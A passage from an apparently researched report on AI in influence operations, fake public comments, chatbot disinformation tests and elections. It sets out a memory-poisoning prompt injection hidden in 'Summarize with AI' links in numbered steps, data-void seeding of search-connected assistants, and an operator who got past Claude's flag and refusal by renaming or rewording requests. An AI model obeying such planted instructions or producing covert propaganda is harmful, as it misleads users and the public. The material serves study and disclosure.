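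Doublespeed did not respond to 404 Media's requests for comment about its service or this breach. 404 Media's *Hacker Compromises a16z-Backed Phone Farm* describes a later incident in which a hacker tried to make the accounts post memes calling the investor the "antichrist".

The breach is unusually good evidence because it revealed equipment and accounts that the company had not chosen to show. It supports the claims about automation and phones, and suggests that the same system was used for several products, which would meet the condition of repeat sale. It does not show that the company ran the thousands of accounts it advertised, or that the posts led to any sales.

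### CiviClick and the Southern California air-quality rules

Businesses also need to persuade regulators, who often invite public comments before they decide. The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air quality for 17 million people around Los Angeles. In June 2025, its board voted seven to five to reject two rules that would have charged manufacturers fees on gas furnaces and water heaters and set sales targets for electric ones. The board had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules, whereas the district's agenda items usually attract fewer than ten.

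*AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times investigation carried by Government Technology, cites public records showing that the comments came through CiviClick, a Washington company that bills itself as "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". CiviClick was hired by Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant and partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, the owner of the gas utility SoCalGas. Klink did not answer the newspaper's questions about who paid for the campaign, and his firm's connection with Sempra does not prove that Sempra did.

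Klink and CiviClick had already described their work in a sponsored interview, Campaigns and Elections' *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company contacted more than half a million people from its database of "advocates". That is roughly one message for every 25 people contacted, which would not require forgery. Klink said CiviClick guaranteed results. When the district amended the rules halfway through, the company ran a second round that produced three times as many emails as the first.

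#### How officials checked the comments

District staff first examined language patterns and metadata, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* describes some of the suspicious emails. One thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Several came from the same CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. The shared address is less suspicious than it sounds, because an advocacy platform might send mail that way even for people who had agreed to it.

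Staff then contacted 172 people whose names were on the comments. Only five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent a message, and three said they knew nothing about it.

Critics have emphasised that most of those who replied disowned their letters, but five replies are too few to estimate how many comments in the whole campaign were false. If the five were typical of all the senders, about 12,000 of the 20,000 comments would be false. If the 172 people contacted were typical and everyone who did not reply had really written, about 350 would be false. People who had never heard of the campaign might have been more likely to reply, because they were alarmed, or less likely, because they took the enquiry for spam. The district concluded that it could not judge the authenticity of the whole batch.

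CiviClick did not respond to the Los Angeles Times before its first story. Clevinger later told the newspaper and Takemura that the company had not used AI tools in this campaign, although it does offer clients AI to personalise messages. In the sponsored interview, he had contrasted CiviClick's "personalized 1-to-1 messages" with the form letters that other platforms send, but software can personalise letters without AI by combining prepared paragraphs. The first story's headline went further than the evidence in calling the comments "AI-generated". The newspaper acknowledged in the story that it was unclear how the campaign had used AI, and district officials never concluded that AI wrote the comments.

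CiviClick may not have been the only bulk sender. *Was an AI-generated public comment filed in your name?*, Public Comment Search's database of comments on the two rules, lists Swing Strategies, a Sacramento firm, alongside CiviClick.

#### Whether the comments changed the vote

District insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the decision, and Klink believes that CiviClick "made the ultimate difference". A small influence could have mattered, because one member changing sides would have produced a tie. But the board was under other pressure too. In a statement to the newspaper, Klink mentioned opposition from almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups. The local US attorney had threatened to sue over any ban or penalty on gas appliances, and many of the roughly 250 people who joined the meeting spoke about costs. Nobody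 has isolated the effect of the emails, and Klink has a professional interest in claiming that they worked.

### Other campaigns aimed at public officials

CiviClick faced similar complaints in North Carolina, where two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline. The people named as senders told the commissioners that they had not written the emails.

In the San Francisco Bay Area, opponents of other air-quality rules sent emails through Speak4, a platform that also advertises AI. A watchdog group obtained 85 of the emails, and the San Francisco Chronicle confirmed that at least ten were sent in people's names without their consent, according to the environmental group Sierra Club (2026). One of the ten, Anthony Clewis, said, "This was forged. I never wrote the letter." This is stronger evidence of impersonation than the five replies in Southern California, but the evidence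 that AI was used is no stronger. The Los Angeles Times corrected Nichols's opinion column *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments*, which had stated that the group behind the emails, Common Sense Coalition, used AI. The group says it did not.

Automated responses also swamped a British government consultation on smoking and youth vaping in October 2023. The health department classified 90,835 of the 118,756 responses as coming from bots, according to the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026). Nearly all of the bot responses opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. Excluding them changed the result from 81.3% opposition to 79.6% support, according to the study's results in Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026).

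The department noticed the bots because their data did not fit the path a person takes through the form. The bots also sent many identical responses from a few internet addresses. The department excluded their responses, and the ban on disposable vapes later became law. The department refused to release the metadata, so the researchers could not check whether it had classified the responses correctly. They also could not identify the sender.

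The "AI bots", as The Guardian called them, only ticked boxes. All but two answered just three questions, and none wrote any text. A simple script could do that, so the case is evidence of automation, not of generative AI. Language models would matter more in a consultation that asks for written answers, because a campaign could use them to give every invented citizen a different argument.

A European Union consultation on tobacco seems to have attracted AI-generated responses. The French anti-tobacco group Génération Sans Tabac, in *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation*, describes an investigation that traced almost all of them to a single tool developed by Philip Morris International. The company promoted its campaign, "Your Voice Your Choice", through posters in tobacconists' shops and emails to customers, and its name appeared only in small print. Many people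 who used the tool may have sincerely opposed the new rules. Génération Sans Tabac campaigns against the industry, so its account of the company's motives deserves some caution.

### Help, hidden advertising and impersonation

Whose message it is matters more than whether AI wrote it, and usually depends on whether the named person exists, whether that person agreed to this particular message, and whether the audience can see who paid for or organised it.

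| Conduct | Example | Identity and consent | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful help with writing | An advocacy group asks supporters to write to a regulator | Real people choose to send a message | The organiser is visible |
| Undisclosed advertising | Doublespeed's accounts promote supplements | The speakers do not exist | The accounts often hide that the posts are ads |
| Impersonation | The Bay Area letter in Anthony Clewis's name | A real person did not agree | The regulator sees a false sender |

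The first example, from the other side of the Southern California dispute, is Earthjustice's *Tell SoCal regulators*, which urged people to write to the same district in favour of strong rules. Using a model to draft such letters would not make them deceptive if the senders read and approved them. A regulator might still give 1,000 letters from one campaign less weight than 1,000 written independently, because the campaign letters took less effort.

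Other cases are less clearly deceptive. The Philip Morris tool disclosed its sponsor, but in a place where few people would look. Planning Magazine describes a British service that lets a resident object to housing projects and then automatically sends the comment to every project under review. The resident is real and has agreed in general, but may know nothing about most of the projects. Consent is also weak if a firm writes a letter in the name of someone who once ticked a box to join a database of "advocates".

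A rule that applied only to AI would miss much of this deception. California's SB 1159, which GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) lists as signed into law in September, began as a proposal to let public agencies ignore AI-generated comments. That proposal would not have covered the letter in Clewis's name if Common Sense Coalition is right that it used no AI.

### Why the evidence is thin

Evidence about ordinary businesses is much more limited than about political operations. Meta and Anthropic publish reports on the influence networks they find, but Doublespeed's accounts became known through a hacker, and the Californian campaigns through public records requests. In one Californian case, a consultant also helped reveal the campaign by advertising his success.

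Public agencies often have to release the comments they receive, which may be why journalists have found more about lobbying than about fake customers. No similar law gives outsiders access to a company's prompts or its contract with a marketing agency. A platform can see the finished post, but a single invented testimonial on a brand's own account involves no network of linked accounts to detect. An AI developer can see the request, but "write 20 short comments from happy customers" could come from a fraudulent seller or from a designer who needs sample text for a web page. To distinguish them, the developer would have to know where the comments were used, and a fraudulent seller has no reason to disclose that.

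## Tests of AI assistants as carriers of false and manipulative content

The businesses and campaigns described so far had to reach people through feeds, adverts, search results or official inboxes. Many people now ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which can read several web pages and write one answer. A page with almost no visitors can still influence people if an assistant uses it.

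A test that only counts false answers does not show what caused an assistant to give a misleading one. The model may have relied on a bad source or made something up, although nobody set out to deceive it. An outsider may have planted material for assistants to find. The company that runs the assistant may also have decided what the assistant should promote or avoid.

### How a web page reaches an answer

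One way false claims can reach AI assistants is through training data. Developers collect text from the web, often from the Common Crawl archive, and a model trained on it may repeat a claim years later without naming a source. According to DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), the archive held 37 pages from the English-language site of Pravda, a network of pro-Russian websites, in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

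Archived pages do not always end up in a model, because developers filter what they collect. DFRLab gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening of an article by the Russian state outlet RT about American biolabs in Ukraine, and the model completed it almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. In the same test, the model did not reproduce articles from a Doppelganger website, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Llama's training data ends in December 2023, before Pravda published most of its articles, so the test cannot show whether newer models have absorbed them.

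In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, a 2026 study in *Nature*, Waight, Yang and colleagues measured how training on state media changes a model's answers. They further trained a version of Llama 2 on media that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers to questions in Chinese about China's politics were more pro-government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. Documents with text matching these media made up 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public training collection, and as much as 24% of those that mention political leaders or institutions. According to Messing, a co-author, newer models complete phrases from state media more often than the models in the study did. China's government controls its media mainly to influence people, but that control can also affect chatbots without being aimed at them.

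False content can reach an assistant's answers much faster through live search. The assistant turns the user's question into search queries, retrieves some pages and summarises them. On a widely reported subject, it will usually find reliable pages as well as bad ones. When hardly any reliable sources have covered the subject, which researchers call a data void, the deceiver's page may be all it finds.

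In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) tested how easily someone could exploit such gaps. They created 56 data voids, published a single page with a fabricated story for each, and waited 25 days. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each subject in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone. In 31% of the 504 answers, the assistant used the planted page or at least listed it as a source.

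The choice of website mattered most. Pages on established sites appeared in 56% of answers, and pages on new sites that the researchers had submitted to search engines appeared in 29%. Pages on new sites that had not been submitted never appeared. Content farms that relaunch lapsed web addresses may therefore have an advantage with assistants as well as with Google Discover.

Sceptical questions did not reliably stop the assistants from using the planted pages, but they did lead to more warnings. Among answers that used a planted page, 41% of those to sceptical questions included some expression of doubt, compared with 16% of those to neutral ones. Overall, 73% of the answers that used a planted page contained no warning.

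The 31% figure applies only to people who ask about the planted story. Every question included the story's key term or false premise, and Guerra and colleagues did not test how a deceiver would get people to ask such questions. The whole study cost $1,080, or about $19 per subject, so getting people to ask could easily cost more than planting the pages.

### NewsGuard's repeated tests

NewsGuard has tested the leading chatbots regularly since 2024. Its analysts take claims from the company's database of known falsehoods and give every chatbot three prompts about each one. An innocent prompt asks neutrally about the claim, a leading prompt assumes it is true and asks for details, and a malign prompt asks for help spreading it, sometimes with instructions meant to bypass the chatbot's safeguards. With 10 claims and 11 chatbots, one round produces 330 answers.

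NewsGuard (2025) reported that the chatbots spread false claims in 35% of answers in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported a rate of just over 28% for January 2026.

The rise to 35% does not necessarily mean that the models had become worse at recognising falsehoods. Desmarais (2025) reports in Euronews that the chatbots had stopped declining questions when they lacked information. Suppose a chatbot declines 30% of questions and answers 18% falsely, so that about 26% of the answers it gives are false. If it starts answering every question and has the same error rate on those it used to decline, the share of questions it answers falsely rises from 18% to about 26%, even though its answers are as accurate as before.

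#### Pro-China claims in Mandarin and English

*Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) describes the July 2026 round, which used 660 prompts, half in English and half in Mandarin, about ten pro-China claims. In response to innocent and leading prompts, the chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English.

One prompt was about whether millions of Taiwanese citizens had signed a petition to impeach their president. Mistral's assistant replied in English that there was no credible evidence for this, but in Mandarin it confirmed the story and cited Xinhua, a Chinese state news agency. Microsoft's Copilot supported the same claim with an article from a site that the French government had linked to Chinese state media employees.

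Without the malign prompts, the sample is 220 answers per language, so the nine-point gap represents about 20 answers. All the answers concern the same ten claims, and a different ten might have produced a larger or smaller gap. Results for individual products are even less certain. Meta AI's rates of 10% in English and 25% in Mandarin correspond to two and five false answers out of 20. The test also included Gemini 2.0, which is older than the version that academics had tested in April 2025.

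How often the chatbots repeated a claim depended more on its subject than on the language. In English, they repeated 33% of claims about Taiwan and 15% of claims about the West. In Mandarin, they repeated 38% and 25%. The gap between the subjects was therefore narrower in Mandarin (13 points) than in English (18 points), although Lin and Blachez write that it was wider. Their explanation for the gap is still plausible. They say foreign media rarely cover local news in Taiwan, which leaves Chinese state media as a main source in either language.

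Waight and colleagues provide stronger evidence that language affects the tone of answers. Nine people compared answers about China's leaders and institutions without knowing the original language of each, and rated the Chinese-language one as more favourable in 75% of comparisons. But these more favourable answers were not necessarily false.

Mistral told NewsGuard that it filters disinformation sources out of its training data and blocks untrustworthy sites during conversations. Perplexity replied that no AI system can guarantee perfect accuracy and that users should check the sources it cites. Meta said it was reviewing the answers. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek did not respond.

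#### What the wording of a prompt does to the score

A chatbot passes a leading prompt by contradicting the user and a malign prompt by refusing the request. Refusal tests the chatbot's safeguards and is weak evidence of what an ordinary user would learn from it. An average across innocent, leading and malign prompts therefore depends partly on how many of each the tester includes. If a chatbot fails on 15% of innocent, 35% of leading and 65% of malign prompts, with equal numbers of each, its average failure rate is 38%, or 25% without the malign prompts.

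This probably explains much of NewsGuard's best-known result, its March 2025 finding that ten chatbots repeated claims from the Pravda network 33% of the time. DW later obtained unpublished figures, apparently from the same test, which put the failure rate for neutral and leading prompts at around 16%. If each kind of prompt made up a third of the test, the chatbots must have failed on about two-thirds of the malign ones. The 33% for Mandarin in July 2026 excludes malign prompts, so the matching figures do not mean that the chatbots performed equally well in both tests.

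NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test without malign prompts. NPR, an American broadcaster, and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions about false stories from Russia, China and Iran. Half of the questions were neutral and half assumed the story was true. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, every chatbot rejected the premise. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. The remaining answers included both muddled responses and complete failures.

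NPR also entered the questions into search engines. A search failed only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. Even by that generous standard, search engines failed more often than chatbots. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, but Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of the stories they appeared for.

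Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the answers counted as failures offered useful context and links. But context can come too late to help. Meta AI told a user that a French magazine had reported on thousands of Ukrainian soldiers staying in France illegally. The report was forged, and Meta AI did not mention until the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could not find official confirmation.

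### The Pravda network: deliberate seeding or missing sources

Pravda is a network of about 150 websites that republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, or almost 10,000 a day. The Decoder examined one of its pages, which had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, saw the huge output and few readers as a sign that the network was aimed at chatbots, and called the tactic "LLM grooming", after large language models.

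NewsGuard took its 33% figure as evidence that the tactic was working. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disagreed in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review. They objected that NewsGuard had not published its full set of prompts, had used obscure questions designed to evade safety filters, and had included in the 33% some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation.

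In April 2025, researchers in Manchester and Bern put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. Five questions came from NewsGuard, three concerned widely debunked claims and five matched very specific stories on Pravda sites. They asked each chatbot every question four times in each city, which produced 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim, and 8% referred to a Pravda site. Four answers used a Pravda link to support a falsehood.

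All 34 answers that referred to Pravda were responses to NewsGuard's questions or the very specific ones. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would also have affected answers on well-known subjects, and conclude that the chatbots used Pravda because they found no better sources. The study repeated only 13 different questions, so it is weak evidence about chatbots in general.

Missing sources and deliberate seeding could also both be part of the explanation. A planted page is most likely to succeed where it has no competition, which is the pattern the researchers found. They reply that Pravda copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject, and that a network trying to exploit data voids would concentrate on obscure topics. This is a good argument that Pravda does not choose its topics carefully, but a network that publishes almost 10,000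 articles a day can fill many gaps by accident, and Guerra's experiment shows that one page can be enough.

The operators' intention is harder to establish. The network's sites have few readers and are easy for crawlers to copy, which fits a plan to influence chatbots but also fits a contractor that wants to show its client a large output. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the first explanation. Four days after Axios reported the Pravda findings, it launched a service to protect AI models from foreign influence (NewsGuard, 2025). Some developers have acted on the risk. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose makers removed the network's sites from its training data.

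#### Why other tests give such different results

Later tests of Russian claims have found failure rates from about half of NewsGuard's 33% to more than double it. Demos, a British think tank, analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. About one answer in six supported or amplified the claims, 52% debunked them, and 31% used them without mentioning their source, according to InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026). OpenAI replied that ChatGPT cites its sources openly and that the company works to detect covert influence campaigns.

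The highest figures come from *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a brief by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which analyses disinformation in online media. The brief tested models on subjects chosen because they had little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims in 70% of its 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71% of its 128. An earlier NewsGuard audit found that Claude repeated pro-Kremlin falsehoods 15% of the time.

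| Test | Subject of the questions | Answers that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Alyukov and colleagues | Pravda claims, some widely debunked | 5% |
| Demos | Claims by one sanctioned Russian organisation | About 17% |
| NPR | Recent Russian, Chinese and Iranian claims | About 25%, including muddled answers |
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Pravda claims, apparently with malign prompts | 33% |
| GDI | Kremlin-aligned claims in data voids | 70% to 71% |

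The tests use different definitions of failure, and GDI's figure includes contested claims that may not be false. But the order of the results is consistent with chatbots doing worst where reliable sources are scarce. None of the tests used a random sample of real users' questions, so they do not measure how often users receive false answers.

An assistant that cites credible sources can still give false answers. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) compared four assistants on 100 claims and found that Perplexity cited the most credible sources. But in NewsGuard's August 2025 round, 47% of Perplexity's answers contained a false claim, according to Desmarais. The two tests used different questions, which may partly explain the contrast, but an assistant can also misread a good source. NPR cites a study in which the cited pages did not support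 about one in nine claims in Google's AI summaries.

Conversely, an assistant can cite a bad source and correct its claims. *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (The Insider, 2026) describes a Reporters Without Borders finding that most chatbots give users access to material from Russian state outlets under EU sanctions. That may be a legal problem, but it deceives users only if the chatbot hides the source or presents its claims as reliable.

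### Businesses that plant instructions and pages

Ordinary companies also try to influence assistants. In February 2026, Microsoft security researchers reported that businesses had hidden instructions behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". The trick relies on some assistants' memory feature, which stores facts and preferences for later conversations.

1. The company puts a button on its website or a link in an email. The link contains the address of an assistant and a request already filled in.
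2. A reader who clicks it expects a summary. The request does ask for one, but it also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.
3. If the assistant obeys, it stores the instruction as though the reader had chosen it.
4. Weeks later, the reader asks for advice on a product, and the assistant may favour the company.

The researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic for 60 days and found 50 such prompts from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and law. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Some prompts inserted whole passages of advertising copy. Free tools generate the links, and their makers advertise them as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs" (SEO is search engine optimisation).

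This is manipulation even if the company deserves its recommendation, because the reader never agreed to the preference. How well the technique works is less clear. Microsoft calls it "already widespread", but the researchers did not report how many people clicked or how many recommendations changed, and their examples of ruined investors and endangered children are hypothetical. They acknowledge that results varied between assistants and over time. Microsoft says it has added protections to Copilot and could no longer reproduce several behaviours reported earlier.

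Companies can also write pages that assistants are more likely to quote, a practice called generative engine optimisation. Typical methods include adding statistics, references to other sites and a summary at the top. Earlier research cited by Guerra and colleagues found that adding citations to pages ranked fifth in search results increased their presence in AI answers by up to 115%. In their own experiment, five such features together made no detectable difference, and the results rule out a doubling of the odds.

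The findings may differ because a page in a data void has few competitors. Many companies sell running shoes, so small improvements might decide which one an assistant mentions. A seller who invents a name for a food supplement faces no competition for that name. Guerra and colleagues give the hypothetical example of "Ulvexa". A seller publishes the only pages about it, then praises it in a parents' forum. A parent who asks an assistant whether Ulvexa is safe for children would then get an answer based on the seller's claims.

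### Choices by the company that runs the assistant

The company that runs an assistant can influence its answers without planting content, because it writes the assistant's instructions and chooses its training. Chinese chatbots are an example. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, report that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western chatbots. The Chinese chatbots failed mainly because they often declined to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. A refusal leaves the user uninformed but does not repeat the falsehood, so the 53% is not comparable with the 33% for Mandarin prompts.

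Providers could also use this control to persuade users. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot secretly instructed to argue about basic income barely changed its users' views. A commercial provider might have more success promoting products, since people often ask assistants what to buy and it would not have to wait for a political subject to come up.

InternetUA reports that Carl Miller, a co-author of the Demos study, considers companion apps a particular risk for influence operations because people talk with an invented character over long periods. To influence these conversations, an outsider would need to get material into the app's training data or search results, whereas the app's owner could change what the character says to every user.

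## Field evidence on audiences, elections and trust

People can see a false story, share it, believe it or act on it, and none of these implies the next. A recorded view may come from a bot or from someone who scrolled past the headline. People share posts to mock them as well as to endorse them. A voter who believes a lie about a candidate may already have planned to vote for the opponent. But a rumour of long queues can keep people away from a polling station even if they only half believe it.

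Investigators usually report views and shares because platforms publish those counts. Measuring belief takes a survey, and measuring behaviour takes records such as turnout and a comparable group of people who never saw the material. A study of the Internet Research Agency's 2016 campaign on Twitter did look at opinions and turnout. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) reports that 1% of users saw 70% of the agency's content and that the study detected no effect on either opinions or turnout.

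### How far the known operations spread

Anthropic rated eight of its nine influence operations on the Breakout Scale, and none went above Category Four.

| Operation | Main channels | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Kenyan political astroturfing | Posts written in batches of 50 | One |
| LKM Company | About 70 fake news sites, with X accounts | Two |
| BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri | About 1,000 fake X accounts and a fake news outlet | Two |
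| Network linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group | The group's own broadcasters and social media | Two |
| Bangladeshi fake news | Facebook, YouTube and TikTok | Three |
| Three Iranian state propaganda bodies | Iranian messaging platforms and international ones | Three |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | About 300 fake influencer accounts | Three |
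| Radio Lengo Songo | FM radio, Telegram and local news outlets | Four |
| Russian state-media pipelines | Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT | None given |

Most of the content drew little or no authentic engagement, partly because Anthropic closed several operations before they could build an audience.

An operation with a low rating can still seriously harm a few people. In the MEK-linked case, an operator had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then impersonate him in live conversations with his contacts inside Iran. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise the account was AI-assisted. The operators also compiled profiles of people inside Iran that included their arrest histories.

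The operator of the UAE-linked campaign used Claude to write testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, where reaching a few diplomats mattered more than gaining followers. Anthropic's list of trends mentions ghost-written testimony delivered in a live session, but in its case study the company says it cannot confirm that the testimony reached its intended audience.

### Radio Lengo Songo and the Russian state media

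The widest authentic reach in Anthropic's report came through broadcasters that already had an audience. A Russian-speaking operator used Claude to produce daily material for Radio Lengo Songo, a station on 98.9 FM in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, had created and funded the station in 2017, according to the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner.

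The operator told Claude to work pro-Russian and anti-French talking points into the stories and to avoid formatting that would look machine-written. The scripts went out as the work of Central African journalists. The operation also offered places on a Russian training programme for foreign journalists in return for airtime on the national broadcaster.

Claude also helped manage the station's staff. It wrote employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent", and drew up criteria for scoring the staff's articles. The operator's side scored the articles against these criteria, then asked Claude to recommend whom to keep and whom to dismiss. When Claude flagged the political weighting, the operator gave the weighting a neutral name and carried on. The operator also asked Claude to name real people as militants, to provoke the security forces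 into acting against them. Claude refused, and the operator then attributed such claims to anonymous sources.

Anthropic put the operation in Category Four because the station broadcast the content daily and local news outlets carried it. The local coverage is the stronger reason, since a station airing its own propaganda doesn't show that the content spread beyond its source. Anthropic gives no listener figures. The station was already on air five years before ChatGPT's release, so AI did not create its audience, though it may have made the schedule cheaper to fill.

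In the second case, Anthropic removed four accounts whose users supplied Russian state media:

- A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova turned Romanian and Moldovan news into Russian-language articles. Several outlets then carried the same story, which made it look independently confirmed.
- A contractor wrote articles in Latin American Spanish for Sputnik and for a supposedly independent Telegram channel.
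- An employee of a state-owned outlet produced captions, tickers and voiceover scripts for live television.

Anthropic matched some of Claude's output to published material. One matching Telegram post had about 2,000 views, and at least one piece of television copy aired. Anthropic could not tell how much of the outlets' output came from Claude. The claim of wide reach therefore rests on the size of the broadcasters' potential audience, not on a count of people who saw or heard the AI-written items.

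Other operators reach readers through legitimate publications. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped an Iranian effort to place almost 100 fabricated stories by seven imaginary reporters in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Darren Linvill, a Clemson University researcher, said the copy seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish it. Operators using this method need to deceive only a few editors. Ahmed does not report how many people read the stories.

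### More output of low quality

Graphika's November 2025 review supports Anthropic's finding about engagement. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy examined nine documented campaigns, mostly linked to Russia or China, and found that speed and scale had grown while quality stayed low. They saw poor grammar, stiff synthetic presenters, and profile pictures that still carried an AI tool's watermark. One Chinese network republished articles from the state broadcaster CGTN to hide their origin, but left the CGTN logo on some of the pictures.

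Estimates of a campaign's reach depend heavily on the measure used. Shadow Play, a group of at least 30 pro-China YouTube channels, collected 730,000 subscribers and 120 million views across about 4,500 videos, or roughly 27,000 views per video. Yet some videos had no comments, and others had comments that probably came from fake accounts. The public data are not enough to tell whether somebody bought the views or real people watched without reacting.

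CopyCop, a Russian operation with more than 200 fake websites, also received minimal engagement on its posts, but a French government agency judged its visibility to be very high. Both assessments can be right, because copies, news reports and debunkings spread a story without increasing engagement on the original post.

Graphika chose well-documented campaigns, so its sample favours careless ones. The review also predates the current generation of models, so its finding about quality may become outdated sooner than its finding about reach.

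### What the elections of 2024 showed

Before the 2024 elections, European Commission vice-president Věra Jourová compared political deepfakes to "an atomic bomb" that could change voters' preferences. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* contrasts such warnings with the Alan Turing Institute's conclusion that there was no significant evidence that AI had changed election results.

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every entry in a worldwide database compiled by the magazine WIRED. They judged that 39 of the 78 items were made without deceptive intent. For example, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to speak to voters. They estimated that each of the 39 deceptive items would have cost at most a few hundred dollars to make without AI, using methods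 such as photo editing or hired actors.

The most notorious fake of 2024 was a phone message in which President Biden's cloned voice told people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. Up to 20,000 voters received it. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that the man who made the audio said it took 20 minutes and cost $1, though a voice impersonator could have recorded the same message without AI. It is unknown how many voters stayed home because of the call.

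Crude fakes were also far more common than AI-generated ones. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a News Literacy Project count of misinformation about the American election, in which "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down or misleadingly cut video, appeared seven times as often as AI-generated content. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than twenty to one.

Kapoor and Narayanan's review has clear limits, some of which they acknowledge. The database contains only cases that somebody noticed, and 78 is suspiciously few for a year of elections around the world. Another list, covering a longer period, has 133. One entry turned out to show a human actor, and four were financial scams. The cost estimates compare a single fake made with AI to a single fake made without it, so they do not cover campaigns that need thousands of different texts or long conversations with individual people. They make a good case that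 these particular fakes did not need AI, but the database cannot show how the fakes affected voters.

The companies' own reviews were also reassuring. Meta described AI's impact on its platforms during the 2024 elections as modest and limited in scope. Anthropic found that election-related activity made up less than 0.5% of the use of its models, rising to just over 1% shortly before the US election. Even a small share of use could reach a large audience, however, because a single request can produce an article that many people read.

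### The votes of 2025 and 2026

Before Moldova's parliamentary election on 28 September 2025, operators used AI in state media and in covert social media campaigns. The former Sputnik editor amplified fabricated, defamatory claims about President Maia Sandu through established outlets. Operation Undercut, a Russian-aligned campaign, posted AI-generated cartoons and altered videos on TikTok and X that accused Sandu and her party of corruption. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy saw no sign that Undercut's posts gained traction beyond its own accounts and those that amplified it. Neither investigation surveyed Moldovan voters, so the case is evidence only about distribution.

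Openly political groups used AI on a much larger scale in the American midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, and 90% of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republicans, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). This spending was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, which must therefore have been below about $62,000. The ratio is nearly meaningless with such a low baseline, particularly if nobody counted these ads as carefully in 2024.

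The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) describes an earlier count of ads that used AI, which researchers compiled by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers, and looking for AI visuals in ads they already tracked. By 4 September they had found at least 164 ads, backed by just under $80 million, compared with 33 in their first report in May. They call the total an undercount. Their method probably also finds honest users of AI more easily than dishonest ones, because disclaimers are easy to search for.

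Most of the money went on showing the ads, and many were not meant to look real. Tuquero (2026), in *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions*, describes one, viewed millions of times, in which the Texas Senate candidate James Talarico appears in a dress and sings a parody of "My Favorite Things" about transgender children. Few viewers can have thought the performance was real, but viewers may still have got a false idea of his policies. The view count does not show whether they did, or whether the ad changed anyone's vote.

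Only 8% of American adults said they had asked a chatbot for information about the 2026 election, according to a Pew survey cited in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026). Bode and Groome also report a test by Kevin Greene of Princeton University, in which chatbots and AI search summaries were accurate about 92% to 95% of the time on when, where and how to vote, and less often when the question was in Spanish. If 8% of adults each asked one such question, about one adult in 200 would have received a wrong answer.

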